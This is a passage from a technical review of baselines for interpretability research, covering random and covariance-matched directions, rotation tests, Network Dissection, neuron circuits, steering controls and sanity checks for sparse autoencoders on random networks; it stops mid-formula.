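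Henry relies instead on a comparison with random directions. In each of 472 combinations of model and concept, removing the concept's direction reduced the separation more than removing any of ten random directions did. This result doesn't depend on width, and it rules out the possibility that removing just any direction would destroy the separation. It is still weaker than it sounds. With ten random draws, the smallest possible p-value for one combination is 1/11, or about 0.09. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 draws, and a Bonferroni correction for 472 tests would take more than 9,400. Henry also left out 21 combinations, mostly from the GPT-2 family, in which removing the concept's direction did not reduce the separation. Counting them as failures lowers the success rate from 100 to 96 percent.

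The outcome was also close to guaranteed. Removing the direction that connects two class averages makes the averages coincide, at least in the layer where the researcher estimated them, so the classes must move closer together regardless of what the network uses the concept for. Removing a random direction does not guarantee this.

### Directions that resemble the activations

A stricter random baseline uses directions that resemble the network's own activations. Activations vary far more along some directions than others, and a uniformly drawn direction mostly points along those where they vary little. For a covariance-matched direction, the researcher instead draws a random vector from a normal distribution with the same variances and correlations as the real activations, so it leans towards the directions along which they vary most.

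This changes the 1/d result. Choose axes along which the activations are uncorrelated, and let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances along them. If x and y are two independent matched vectors, the average of (x·y)² is the sum of the λᵢ², and the average squared length of each vector is the sum of the λᵢ. The typical squared cosine is therefore about

(λ₁² + λ₂² + …) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² = 1/PR

where PR is the participation ratio, a measure of how many dimensions the activations effectively use. If all the variances are equal, PR equals d and the earlier result returns. If one variance dwarfs the rest, PR is close to 1.

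*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports participation ratios between 8.6 and 14.7 in four language models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, measured at the last position before the model's answer. By the formula above, two unrelated matched directions there have a typical cosine of about 0.26 to 0.34. A cosine of 0.2 between two concepts would therefore be unremarkable compared with matched directions, though far outside the range for uniform directions in a layer of 4,096 units.

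Changing the null has already overturned some conclusions. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pushed activations in the middle of GPT-2 small along different directions and measured how much the model's next-word predictions changed. Matched directions had a larger effect than uniform ones. They also tested directions from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are separate networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few components, called latents, from a large dictionary. Latent directions always had more effect than uniform ones, but whether they had more effect than matched ones depended on the type of SAE and how few latents it used at a time. Earlier work had also found that replacing an activation with an SAE's imperfect copy disturbed the model much more than a uniform random change of the same size. With matched directions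 as the baseline, most of this difference disappeared, though the result varied by layer.

A matched null can also be too hard to beat. Reblitz-Richardson found that a single component held 59 percent of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B's residual stream, so nearly all matched directions pointed along it. The 95th percentile of the cosine between two of them was 0.995, which practically no real finding could exceed. Rescaling every component to the same variance first fixes this.

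Rescaling does not always help. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, at the last position before the answer, Reblitz-Richardson tested how well directions for moral concepts fitted into the space spanned by other moral directions. They should fit well, but they scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for matched directions. Rescaling lowered the null only to 0.52, because the activations use few dimensions there. A test that moral directions fail can't show that some other direction, such as one for refusal, is unrelated to morality. Running the test first on a case with a known answer reveals this problem.

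### Three nulls for one direction

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, compared three nulls in one experiment. They tested a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, or less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. To compute it, they took the average difference between the model's activations for the non-sycophantic and sycophantic versions of 128 pairs of examples. Adding this direction to the residual stream raised the model's preference for the non-sycophantic answer by 4.23 on their scale. They then tried 320 random directions from each null, adjusting the strengths so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts about equally.

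| How they drew the random directions | Typical cosine with the real direction | 95th percentile of the effect | Draws with an effect above 4.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 0.014 | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Within the eight directions of greatest variance | 0.338 | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| By flipping the signs of random pairs | 0.577 | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

The first cosine follows from the 1/d result, since Qwen3-14B has 5,120 components at each position and 1/√5,120 is about 0.014. The second is close to 1/√8 ≈ 0.354, the value for a direction that lies entirely within the eight-dimensional space. About nine tenths of the real direction's squared length must therefore lie in that space, so many of the random draws came fairly close to the real direction.

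For the third null, Luo and colleagues reversed a random selection of the 128 differences before averaging them, which is similar to shuffling labels. This does not remove the concept if most of the differences point roughly the same way, because any mixture of plus and minus signs still gives a direction close to that line. Using more pairs does not help, because the shared part of the average and the rest of it shrink at the same rate.

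After correction for three comparisons, the real direction beat the first two nulls at the preset 1 percent level but narrowly failed against the third (p = 0.016). All four draws that exceeded it were near-copies of it, with cosines above 0.80. Luo and colleagues still counted this as a failure, but it is poor evidence that the direction is unrelated to sycophancy. The uniform null tests whether any push of similar strength would work as well, while the sign-flipping null tests whether the labels add anything to what the pairs already have in common.

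### Many random projections together

A single random direction misses almost everything about a concept, but a few hundred together can preserve most of the information in a layer. In a layer with d dimensions, a random direction captures on average 1/d of the squared length of the difference between two inputs' activations. Adding the contributions of k random directions and multiplying by d/k estimates the full squared length, with a typical error of about √(2/k), or 10 percent for 200 directions. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma extends this to all the distances among N points at once. For a given error, the number of directions needed grows only with the logarithm of N and does not depend on d.

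A probe on many random projections can do well even if no single projection represents a concept. Suppose a layer has two units with activations a and b, and the projections are s = 0.6a + 0.8b and t = 0.8a − 0.6b. Neither projection represents a concept, but a probe can recover a exactly by computing 0.6s + 0.8t.

The lemma guarantees that random projections roughly preserve distances, but it doesn't guarantee that they preserve accuracy. If a layer had equally strong, independent noise in all 4,096 dimensions, projecting onto 100 random directions would multiply its d′ by √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. The sentiment network's d′ would fall from 2.8 to 0.44. But groups of 100 random units beat the sentiment neuron, which shows that real noise is not equally strong and independent in every dimension. Random projections do well when the activations occupy far fewer dimensions than the layer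 has.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, examined a method that is open to this error. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model converts a trained image network's activations into scores for named concepts such as "striped", then uses a classifier trained only on those scores. This is meant to let people follow each decision through the concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the concepts with random projections. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose towards that of the original network as the number of projections increased. Models with the same number of named concepts did only marginally better.

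They also prove that if the activations lie in a flat space of m dimensions, a classifier with m or more random projections can reconstruct the activations exactly, as in the two-unit example, and then make the same decisions as the original network. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the scores track the concepts they are named after.

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the scores directly, using artificial images of objects with known shapes, colours and textures. They compared the trained classifier with a fixed one that applies the correct rule from concepts to classes. When the concepts came from images that looked very different from the test images, the trained classifier was right every time, but the fixed one only 21 percent of the time. When an automatic object detector supplied the concept labels, the trained classifier was again right every time, while the fixed one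 was right 4 percent of the time, barely more than the 2.8 percent expected from guessing.

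## Comparing single units with random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) ran an early test of whether concepts are axis-aligned. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they compared single units with random directions and found no difference. They took images that the network had not seen in training and picked those that activated a given unit most strongly. Then they drew a random direction v and picked the images with the highest values of v·φ(x), where φ(x) is the vector of the layer's activations on image x.

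Szegedy and colleagues compared the top images for single units with those for random directions, both in a network that classifies handwritten digits and in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. In the digit network, the top images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top images for a random direction also looked related. The researchers concluded that units are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that the layer's information seems to belong to its activation space as a whole.

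They judged a few rows of images by eye. They did not report how many directions looked meaningful or show random sets of images for comparison. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, provided both a count and a random comparison for BERT, a language model from 2018. For each unit or random direction in the final layer, they collected the ten sentences with the highest values. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set without knowing whether it contained top sentences or randomly drawn ones.

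| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Single units | 25 | 80% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% |
| Random draws | 29 | 14% |

The samples are too small to rule out a true difference of 15 or 20 points between units and random directions. But the annotators clearly found patterns in both far more often than in random sentences.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute many of these patterns to clustering. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so sentences on one topic lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to come from the same cluster and share a topic, even if the direction tracks no concept.

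The patterns also changed with the dataset. Among questions from Quora, unit 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Its top examples from Wikipedia were sentences that began with a date and described a historical event, and its top examples from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. The units that the annotators examined showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

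### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judgment by eye with a score. They worked with convolutional networks, in which each unit applies the same weights at every position in the image and so produces a coarse map of activations. To score the units, they assembled Broden, a set of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, objects and parts of objects. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. The scoring has four steps:

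1. For each unit, find the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions in all the images.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
3. For each concept, compare the marked pixels with the labelled ones across the dataset.
4. Give the unit the concept with the highest score, and call the unit a detector if that score is above 0.04.

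The score in step 3 is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (pixels both marked and labelled) / (pixels marked, labelled or both)

Chance scores are far below the cut-off of 0.04. Suppose a concept covers 1 percent of the pixels and a unit marks 0.5 percent. If the unit marked pixels at random, 1 percent of the marked pixels would fall on the concept, and the IoU would be about 0.003. To reach 0.04, about 11.5 percent of the marked pixels must fall on the concept. Even a unit that marked only the concept would score just 0.5, because it would cover half of the concept's pixels. A "detector" therefore responds to its concept far more than expected by chance, but most of the area it marks may still show something else.

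Bau and colleagues also asked people whether the labels fitted. In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels for units that people had found interpretable, compared with 91 percent of labels written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted only 37 percent of the automatic labels.

Bau and colleagues summarised a layer by its number of unique detectors, the number of different concepts with at least one detector. To test whether this number depends on measuring single units rather than mixtures of them, they applied a random rotation to the 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained to recognise places, such as kitchens and coasts. This produced 256 new components at right angles to one another, each a random mixture of all the units. The rotated layer had 80 percent fewer unique detectors than the original.

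The search for the best concept can't explain this difference, because the rotated components went through the same search, with the same number of components and concepts. The rotation also preserved all the information, since the next layer could undo it.

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) checked that a network could also learn from rotated activations. They froze AlexNet's lower layers and retrained the upper ones from scratch, with and without a random rotation between them. Accuracy reached 51.7 percent with the rotation and 51.9 percent without it. They also applied ten random rotations to each of two networks, one trained on places and one on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs, and the number of unique detectors fell in both.

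Bau and colleagues also rotated the layer gradually. A rotation in 256 dimensions consists of 128 turns in separate planes, each with its own angle, and a partial rotation turns every plane by the same fraction α of its angle. For a random rotation, the angles are spread evenly between 0 and 180 degrees. The average cosine between a unit's axis and its rotated version is then about

sin(πα) / (πα)

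This is 0.98 for a tenth of the rotation, 0.64 for half of it and 0 for all of it. The number of unique detectors fell as the rotation grew, as expected if the units' own axes are special.

### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of network is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Both groups studied AlexNet, and the drop also appeared in the version trained on ImageNet, the dataset Szegedy and colleagues used. They may, however, have examined a later layer than conv5.

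The results more likely differ because the tests used different amounts of the data. Szegedy and colleagues looked at the few top-ranked images. Network Dissection uses the top 0.5 percent of positions in the whole dataset and also counts every labelled pixel that the unit misses. Zhou and colleagues show that the two methods can give different answers for the same direction. After a random rotation, the top images for the component that best matched heads looked highly consistent, but its IoU was lower than that of the best single unit. A direction that mixes several units can have consistent top images because one of those units has an extreme activation on them, and still respond to other things further down the ranking.

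The BERT study fits this explanation, since its annotators also saw only top examples. But it is weaker evidence because BERT's final layer may have had no special axes for a better test to find.

Network Dissection can detect only concepts labelled in Broden, so it would not count a rotated component that perfectly tracked an unlabelled concept. This limitation could account for the 80 percent drop only if rotated components tracked unlabelled concepts much more often than units do, and there is no obvious reason why they should.

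Networks with similar accuracy can have very different numbers of detectors. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training. This version was slightly more accurate than the original (50.5 versus 50.0 percent) but had far fewer detectors. They guess that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes.

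### Better directions than units

The rotation test compares units with typical directions, so it can't show that units are the best directions. In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) searched for a good rotation instead of drawing one at random. They looked for axes along which each position in an image strongly activates only one component, and found interpretable axes in several image networks without using concept labels.

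In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) grouped the activations of an early layer of ResNet50, another image classifier, into 256 clusters and treated each cluster's centre as a direction. They used a separate network to measure how similar the top five images were for each of these directions and for each of the layer's 256 units. The clusters scored higher. This score has the same weakness as inspection by eye, and clustering makes the top images similar almost by design.

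Klindt and colleagues' second test is more informative. A program was given images that strongly activate a direction and had to choose which of two new images also strongly activates it. They made the task harder by using images with less extreme activations. The program still did better with clusters than with units, although the advantage was smaller when it compared images by category than by colour. Untrained networks also showed a gap between clusters and units, so a better direction need not be something the network learned.

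Klindt and colleagues also added the activations of every pair of units. Most pairs scored lower than the better of their two units, but a sizable fraction scored higher. The units that scored best alone improved least when paired with another. This is compatible with the rotation result, since random mixing can usually lower scores even if some mixtures score higher than any single unit.

In language models, the usual way to look for better directions is to train an SAE. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model. They scored each direction automatically. One language model wrote a description of the text that activates the direction, and a model then used the description to predict the activations on other text. The score is the correlation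 between predicted and actual activations. On average, SAE latents scored higher than the stream's own components, random directions and the results of two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues report that the stream's own components were no more interpretable than random directions. (Scores for latents need a null of their own, such as a dictionary of random latents.)

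The rotation test scores only activations, so it also can't show whether the network uses its detectors. Bau's group tested this in a 2020 study by removing units.

### Which layers have preferred axes

Cunningham and colleagues' result for the residual stream is what the design of a transformer would suggest. Elhage and colleagues' argument about rotating word embeddings applies to the whole stream, and the algebra is short. Let h be the stream at one position, written as a row of numbers, and let W be a weight matrix that reads from it. Replace h by hQ, where Q is a rotation, and W by QᵀW, where Qᵀ is the reverse rotation. The next layer then receives

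(hQ)(QᵀW) = h(QQᵀ)W = hW

which is what it received before. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) reports a numerical check in which the two versions agreed to about 14 decimal places.

Each block adds its output to the same stream, so the same rotation has to apply to the embeddings and to everything that writes to or reads from the stream (*ARO*, 2026). Most recent models also normalise the stream before each block reads it. The common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root mean square, which depends only on the vector's length, so a rotation doesn't change the divisor. RMSNorm also multiplies each component by a learned factor, but one can merge these factors into the weights that follow before rotating.

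Inside an MLP block, the nonlinear function prevents this. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). Rotating first changes the result, so the units' axes are different from other axes. Convolutional networks such as AlexNet also apply ReLU to each unit, which is a reason to expect concepts to line up with the units of conv5.

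Some networks with a residual stream apply ReLU to the stream itself. A standard ResNet does this after every addition, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) argues that this ReLU rules out most changes of axes in the stream. Whether a stream has preferred axes therefore depends on the operations the network applies to it.

Comparing separately trained models is another way to look for preferred axes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that the residual streams of transformers with the same design differ by what looks like a uniformly random rotation. An SAE trained on one Pythia-70M model failed on another, but after a suitable rotation it reproduced 85 to 99 percent of the variance in the activations. The evidence that the rotation is random includes its distance from no rotation and the spread of its angles. Both measurements would be nearly the same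 if the second model had the same components in a different order. Single components would still be meaningful in that case, so these measurements can't settle whether the axes are arbitrary.

The algebra shows only that the design gives no reason for axis alignment in the residual stream, so training may still produce some. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that preferred axes emerge in practice and cites work that attributes them to Adam, a widely used training algorithm. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so its updates depend on the choice of axes.

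### Circuits built from neurons

The position of the nonlinear function also matters when researchers look for circuits, which are small sets of components that together produce a behaviour. Many researchers use SAE latents as the components because they believe single neurons mix too many concepts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested that belief on Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

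The behaviour was verb agreement, such as preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents". Arora and colleagues estimated how much each component contributed to the preference for the correct verb. They kept the components that contributed most, the circuit, and replaced the activations of the others with their averages. They then measured faithfulness, the share of the original preference that remained. They also ablated only the circuit, which should eliminate the preference if the circuit is complete.

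In a model with roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, a circuit of about 200 came close to perfect on both measures. It was about as small as the circuits built from SAE latents. The same neuron at two positions in the text counts as two components, so the number of different neurons may be lower. Experiments on two Gemma 2 models supported the result.

Earlier studies had compared latents with the components of the MLP's output, which is a weighted mixture of its neurons' activations after the nonlinear function. Circuits built from these components had to be about 100 times as large as circuits built from the neurons themselves. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the neurons having preferred axes, which the output lacks. A better method for estimating each component's contribution then closed the remaining gap between neurons and latents.

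This comparison tests axis alignment only indirectly, because the MLP's output differs from its neurons in other ways. The output has fewer components, for example, and its most important ones were concentrated in the last two layers, while the important neurons were spread over the model's depth. A more direct test would randomly rotate the neurons' activations and look for circuits among the rotated components. If axis alignment explains the small circuits, the circuits found after rotation should be much larger.

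A circuit can also be small without each of its neurons encoding one concept. One neuron in the verb-agreement circuits has negative activations on English plural subjects. It also has positive activations, though less cleanly, on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. The neuron is useful for agreement, but "plural subject" would describe only part of what it responds to.

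Some single neurons nevertheless had large effects. Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases by scaling one neuron's activation up or down. The automatic description of this neuron was the word "is" in sentences about state capitals.

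### Random directions as controls for steering

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs, to see whether the output changes in the expected way. Adding any direction can disrupt the model if the change is large enough, so researchers often compare the result with the effect of adding random directions of the same length, called norm-matched directions.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used this control to study whether models can report changes to their own activations. The model read a prompt with ten numbered words. The researchers either added a concept's direction to the residual stream at one of the words or changed nothing, and the model had to name the affected position or answer "none". They then repeated the test with 600 random directions per model. The table gives the results in percent.

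| Model | Correct position, concept direction | Correct position, random direction | Any position named, random direction | Any position named, no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6 | 6.7 | 24.9 | 30.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 6.7 |

Random directions almost never led to a correct answer, and the models named a position no more often with them than when nothing had changed. The size of the push therefore can't explain why the concept directions succeeded.

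However, Llama's and Qwen's answers seem to have depended slightly on where a push in a random direction was applied. Every position received the push equally often, so if the answers had nothing to do with the push, a tenth of the positions named would be correct. That would be 2.5 percent of trials for Llama and 0.3 percent for Qwen, but the actual figures were 6.7 and 0.8 percent.

The comparison also gives the concept directions an advantage. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best for concepts, then screened thousands of words, kept the 300 whose directions the models located most accurately, and tested 100 of these on new prompts. They did not screen the random directions, so the gap would probably be smaller for concepts chosen without screening.

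Zou and colleagues conclude that the models do not simply detect anything unusual in their activations. The control only partly supports this because its random directions were uniform. A general detector of unusual activity might miss those but respond to covariance-matched directions, which also had more effect on GPT-2 small. Repeating the test with covariance-matched directions would check for this.

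In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) looked for directions that switch a model's output from one language to another, in seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters. In Qwen 3.5-2B, these directions had much larger effects than random ones. Steering from English towards Chinese raised the share of Chinese characters in the output to 99.4 percent, compared with 2.7 percent for a random direction of the same length. Steering from Chinese towards English lowered the share from 89.0 to 0.1 percent, while a random direction left it at 86.6 percent. Random directions had larger effects in some of the other models.

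Other models responded noticeably to random directions, particularly when they started in Chinese. Some of the larger Qwen models drifted substantially towards English, possibly because they fall back on English when something disturbs them. In Qwen 3.5-2B, removing the language direction in the last layer, without pushing towards English, cut the share of Chinese characters to 17.6 percent, which Srivastav also interprets as a fallback to English.

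A switch to English is weaker evidence for a language direction than a switch to Chinese, unless the researcher knows how often random directions cause the same switch in that model. Srivastav found that steering towards English worked over a wider range of layers and strengths in every model tested both ways. In Qwen 3.5-9B, 82.5 percent of outputs counted as successes when steering towards English, compared with 6.6 percent when steering towards Chinese. These figures do not subtract the success rate of random directions, so part of the difference may come from the model's tendency to fall back to English.

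*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) describes a way to make that correction. For each model and behaviour, the researchers drew five random directions with the same length as the steering direction, and subtracted their effects from the steering direction's effect on each pair of examples. Five draws are too few to show that one direction is exceptional, but they were enough to estimate the average effect of random directions. With the original answer format, the corrected effect was 4.94 on a standardised scale, and ranged only from 4.84 to 5.06 depending on the random direction. With a reversed answer format, the average effect of the steering directions was no larger than that of random ones.

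## Running the same analysis on random networks

A random-network baseline repeats the analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. This removes everything the trained network learned, whereas a random rotation keeps it and changes only the axes. If concept units also appear in the random network, finding them in the trained network is weak evidence that training produced them.

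Suppose an analysis reports a concept unit in 95 percent of networks that have learned the concept and in 90 percent of networks that have learned nothing. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, a positive report raises the probability that a network has learned the concept from 50 percent to only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 percent.

Random networks can contain concept units because different inputs usually produce different activations, whatever the weights. Suppose an untrained network receives word counts, and one of its units happens to have a large weight on the word "match". That unit will respond more to texts about sport than to recipes, even on held-out texts, and the difference will be larger than with shuffled labels. *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties* (2019) describes simulated networks of brain cells with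 random connections. In one such network, about 30 percent of the cells responded differently to low- and high-frequency stimuli, by a test that only about 5 percent would pass with shuffled labels.

### Number units in an untrained network

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, used a random network to challenge a claim about single units. Nasr and colleagues had trained an image classifier on photographs of objects, then shown it 336 pictures, each containing 1 to 30 dots or other shapes. They counted a unit as number-selective if its activation differed significantly between numbers of shapes (p < 0.01) but not between three styles of picture, and if style did not change the effect of number. Of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer, 9.6 percent met these criteria. Nasr and colleagues concluded that a sense of number had emerged from learning to recognise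 objects.

Zhang and Wu repeated the test on the same network with random weights, and 12.8 percent of the units passed. The random network's units also had response curves that peaked at a preferred number, like those researchers had recorded in monkeys.

They also found that the share of selective units in the trained network fell to about 2 percent with 20 pictures for each combination of number and style, and to zero with 80. They attribute the original result to having too few pictures for so many units, but this explanation is incomplete. If the units ignored the pictures' content, about 1 percent would pass by chance, regardless of the number of units or pictures. Many units in both networks must therefore respond to something that changes with number, such as the total length of the shapes' outlines. A unit is disqualified if the test detects that style influences it, and adding pictures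 makes a slight influence easier to detect. The falling share therefore shows that the units do not respond to number alone, not that they passed by luck.

Whichever explanation is right, the comparison with the random network shows that the units' responses don't require learning to recognise objects. The test can give a different result when a network learns about number. Zhang and Wu trained a network of the same design to count, and 68.4 percent of its units passed. About 60 percent still passed with 100 pictures per combination.

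### Sparse autoencoder latents as units

In language models, researchers now often look for concepts in the latents of a sparse autoencoder rather than in neurons. An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns a layer's activations x into a long list of latent activations z, most of which are zero:

z = f(Wx + b)

Here W and b are learned weights and offsets, and f is a function that sets weak values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the layer's activations as a weighted sum of directions, one for each latent:

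x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training makes this copy as accurate as possible while keeping few latents active at a time. The SAE usually has many more latents than the layer has neurons. If the layer stores concepts in superposition, each concept could get its own latent, even though the neurons mix them. Researchers therefore label latents, ablate them and steer with them one at a time, as they do with neurons.

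An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to label, so language models usually write and test descriptions of them, as in Cunningham and colleagues' study. Researchers often cite high average scores on these tests as evidence that an SAE has found the concepts of the model being studied.

### Explaining the latents of random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether those scores depend on the model having learned anything. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of each model:

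- **All weights random.** They replaced every weight matrix, including the word embeddings, with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones.
- **Random weights, trained embeddings.** They did the same but kept the trained matrices that turn words into vectors and vectors back into words.
- **Before training.** They used the published weights from the moment before training began.
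- **Noise input.** They kept the trained weights but gave the model a fresh random vector for each word, so the same word had a different vector every time it appeared.

For each SAE, the researchers sampled 100 latents and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe them. The model was then given texts with some words marked and judged, from the description, whether the latent was active on those words. The score was the probability of ranking a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

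In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained network and the three random-weight networks overlapped, while the noise-input version scored close to 0.5. Measures of how well the SAE reconstructed the activations also separated the noise-input version from the rest better than they separated the trained network from the random-weight ones.

The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues suggest that latents become more specific, and so easier to describe, as SAEs grow. Their SAEs had 64 latents per component of the residual stream, or 32,768 for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so only the larger SAEs had enough latents for every token to have its own. But varying the number of latents in a 160-million-parameter model did not change the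 overall result, so SAE size may be only part of the reason.

A latent that responds to one token is easy to describe and predict. Such latents can occur in a random network because each token always enters the network as the same vector. This is no longer true in the noise-input version, which would explain its low score.

Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how many different tokens each latent responds to. They took the texts that activated the latent most and calculated the entropy of its activation across tokens:

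H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where pᵢ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token i. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

This measure did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise this way. High entropy alone is not enough to identify a learned concept, since the noise-input version had consistently high entropy while its descriptions predicted almost nothing. The best candidates are latents that respond to many tokens and still have an accurate description.

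A plausible description also doesn't guarantee that a latent would reappear if someone retrained the SAE. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. On average, a latent from one SAE had a close match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in about 75 percent of the others, but some latents reappeared in almost none. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of the descriptions of these unstable latents, compared with 11.3 percent for latents that reappeared in nearly every SAE. Removing the unstable latents also damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing the stable ones.

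Random networks do not always score as well as trained ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for concepts in the raw components of three language models, without an SAE. Features from the trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84, and those from random versions scored 0.60 to 0.68, where guessing gives 0.5. The paper attributes the random networks' above-chance scores to similarities between the input embeddings. It used only one set of random weights per model, so its results don't show how much the random scores vary. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing transformers than in random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, may be less directly visible in the input than rare words are in a text.

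### Random dictionaries on a trained network

The results from random transformers leave open whether SAEs find the right directions in a trained model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by keeping the language model intact and randomizing parts of the SAE, which provides a random-direction baseline for a whole dictionary.

They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 components. In one version they froze the decoder, so each latent kept a random direction and training could change only when it activated. In another they froze the encoder weights, so random projections of the activations determined when each latent could be active. In the third, the soft-frozen decoder, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its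 random starting direction.

Korznikov and colleagues' summary compares the random versions with fully trained SAEs on three tests:

- **Interpretability** (0.87 against 0.90) is the share of texts on which a language model, given a latent's description, correctly predicts whether the latent is active.
- **Sparse probing** (0.69 against 0.72) is the accuracy of a probe that reads a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from the single best latent.
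- **Causal editing** (0.73 against 0.72) measures whether changing some latents makes the model place Paris in Japan while it still gives French as the city's language. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at leaving the others alone.

These figures do not all come from the same random version. The next table gives the results for one SAE design.

| Version of the SAE | Variance in activations explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
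|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder came close to the fully trained SAE in probing but not in editing. The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE in editing but did worse in probing. Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 comparisons across two models, several layers and different designs, with three training runs for each version. The fully trained SAE was significantly better at probing in 21 comparisons and at editing in 20, and it explained more variance in all 30.

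An edit that changed nothing would still score 0.5, because the editing score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving the others unchanged. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is therefore only 0.054 above that baseline, while the trained SAE's 0.720 is 0.220 above it. In a later layer of the same model, even the trained SAE scored only 0.512. Similar scores for random versions there are weak evidence about SAEs, because all of them barely beat the baseline.

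The probing result gives a stronger reason for caution. Guessing scores 0.5 on the same scale, so the frozen decoder kept about 87 percent of the trained SAE's margin over chance. The test picks the best of tens of thousands of latents for each concept, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that some latents in a dictionary of that size will match a concept by chance. Probing accuracy can therefore be high because the search is large and the model's activations contain the relevant information, even if the SAE has not found a direction that the model uses.

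### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen directions can represent particular concepts only by luck. They calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any of the 73,728 directions could reach a given concept's direction. This rules out an exact match, but a direction can carry a lot of information about a concept without matching it.

Let r be a latent's random starting direction. At the limit of a cosine of 0.8, its trained direction is

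d = 0.8r + 0.6v

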